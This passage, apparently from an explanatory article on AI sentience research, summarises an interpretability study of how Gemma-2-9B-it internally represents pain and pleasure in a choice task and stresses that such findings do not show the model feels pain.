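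*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) examined how the model Gemma-2-9B-it makes the choice. The model's internal activity differed clearly between prompts about pain and prompts about pleasure. The results for intensity were more complicated, with a peak at a point in the prompt where the model may be comparing the options. The study also altered this activity to find where doing so affected the choice between 2 and 3.

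This kind of research can show whether a model uses a graded representation of pain when it chooses, which the 2024 study could only infer from the model's answers. It cannot show that the model feels pain. The six-number agent also stores harm as a graded internal quantity, and changing that quantity changes the agent's choice.
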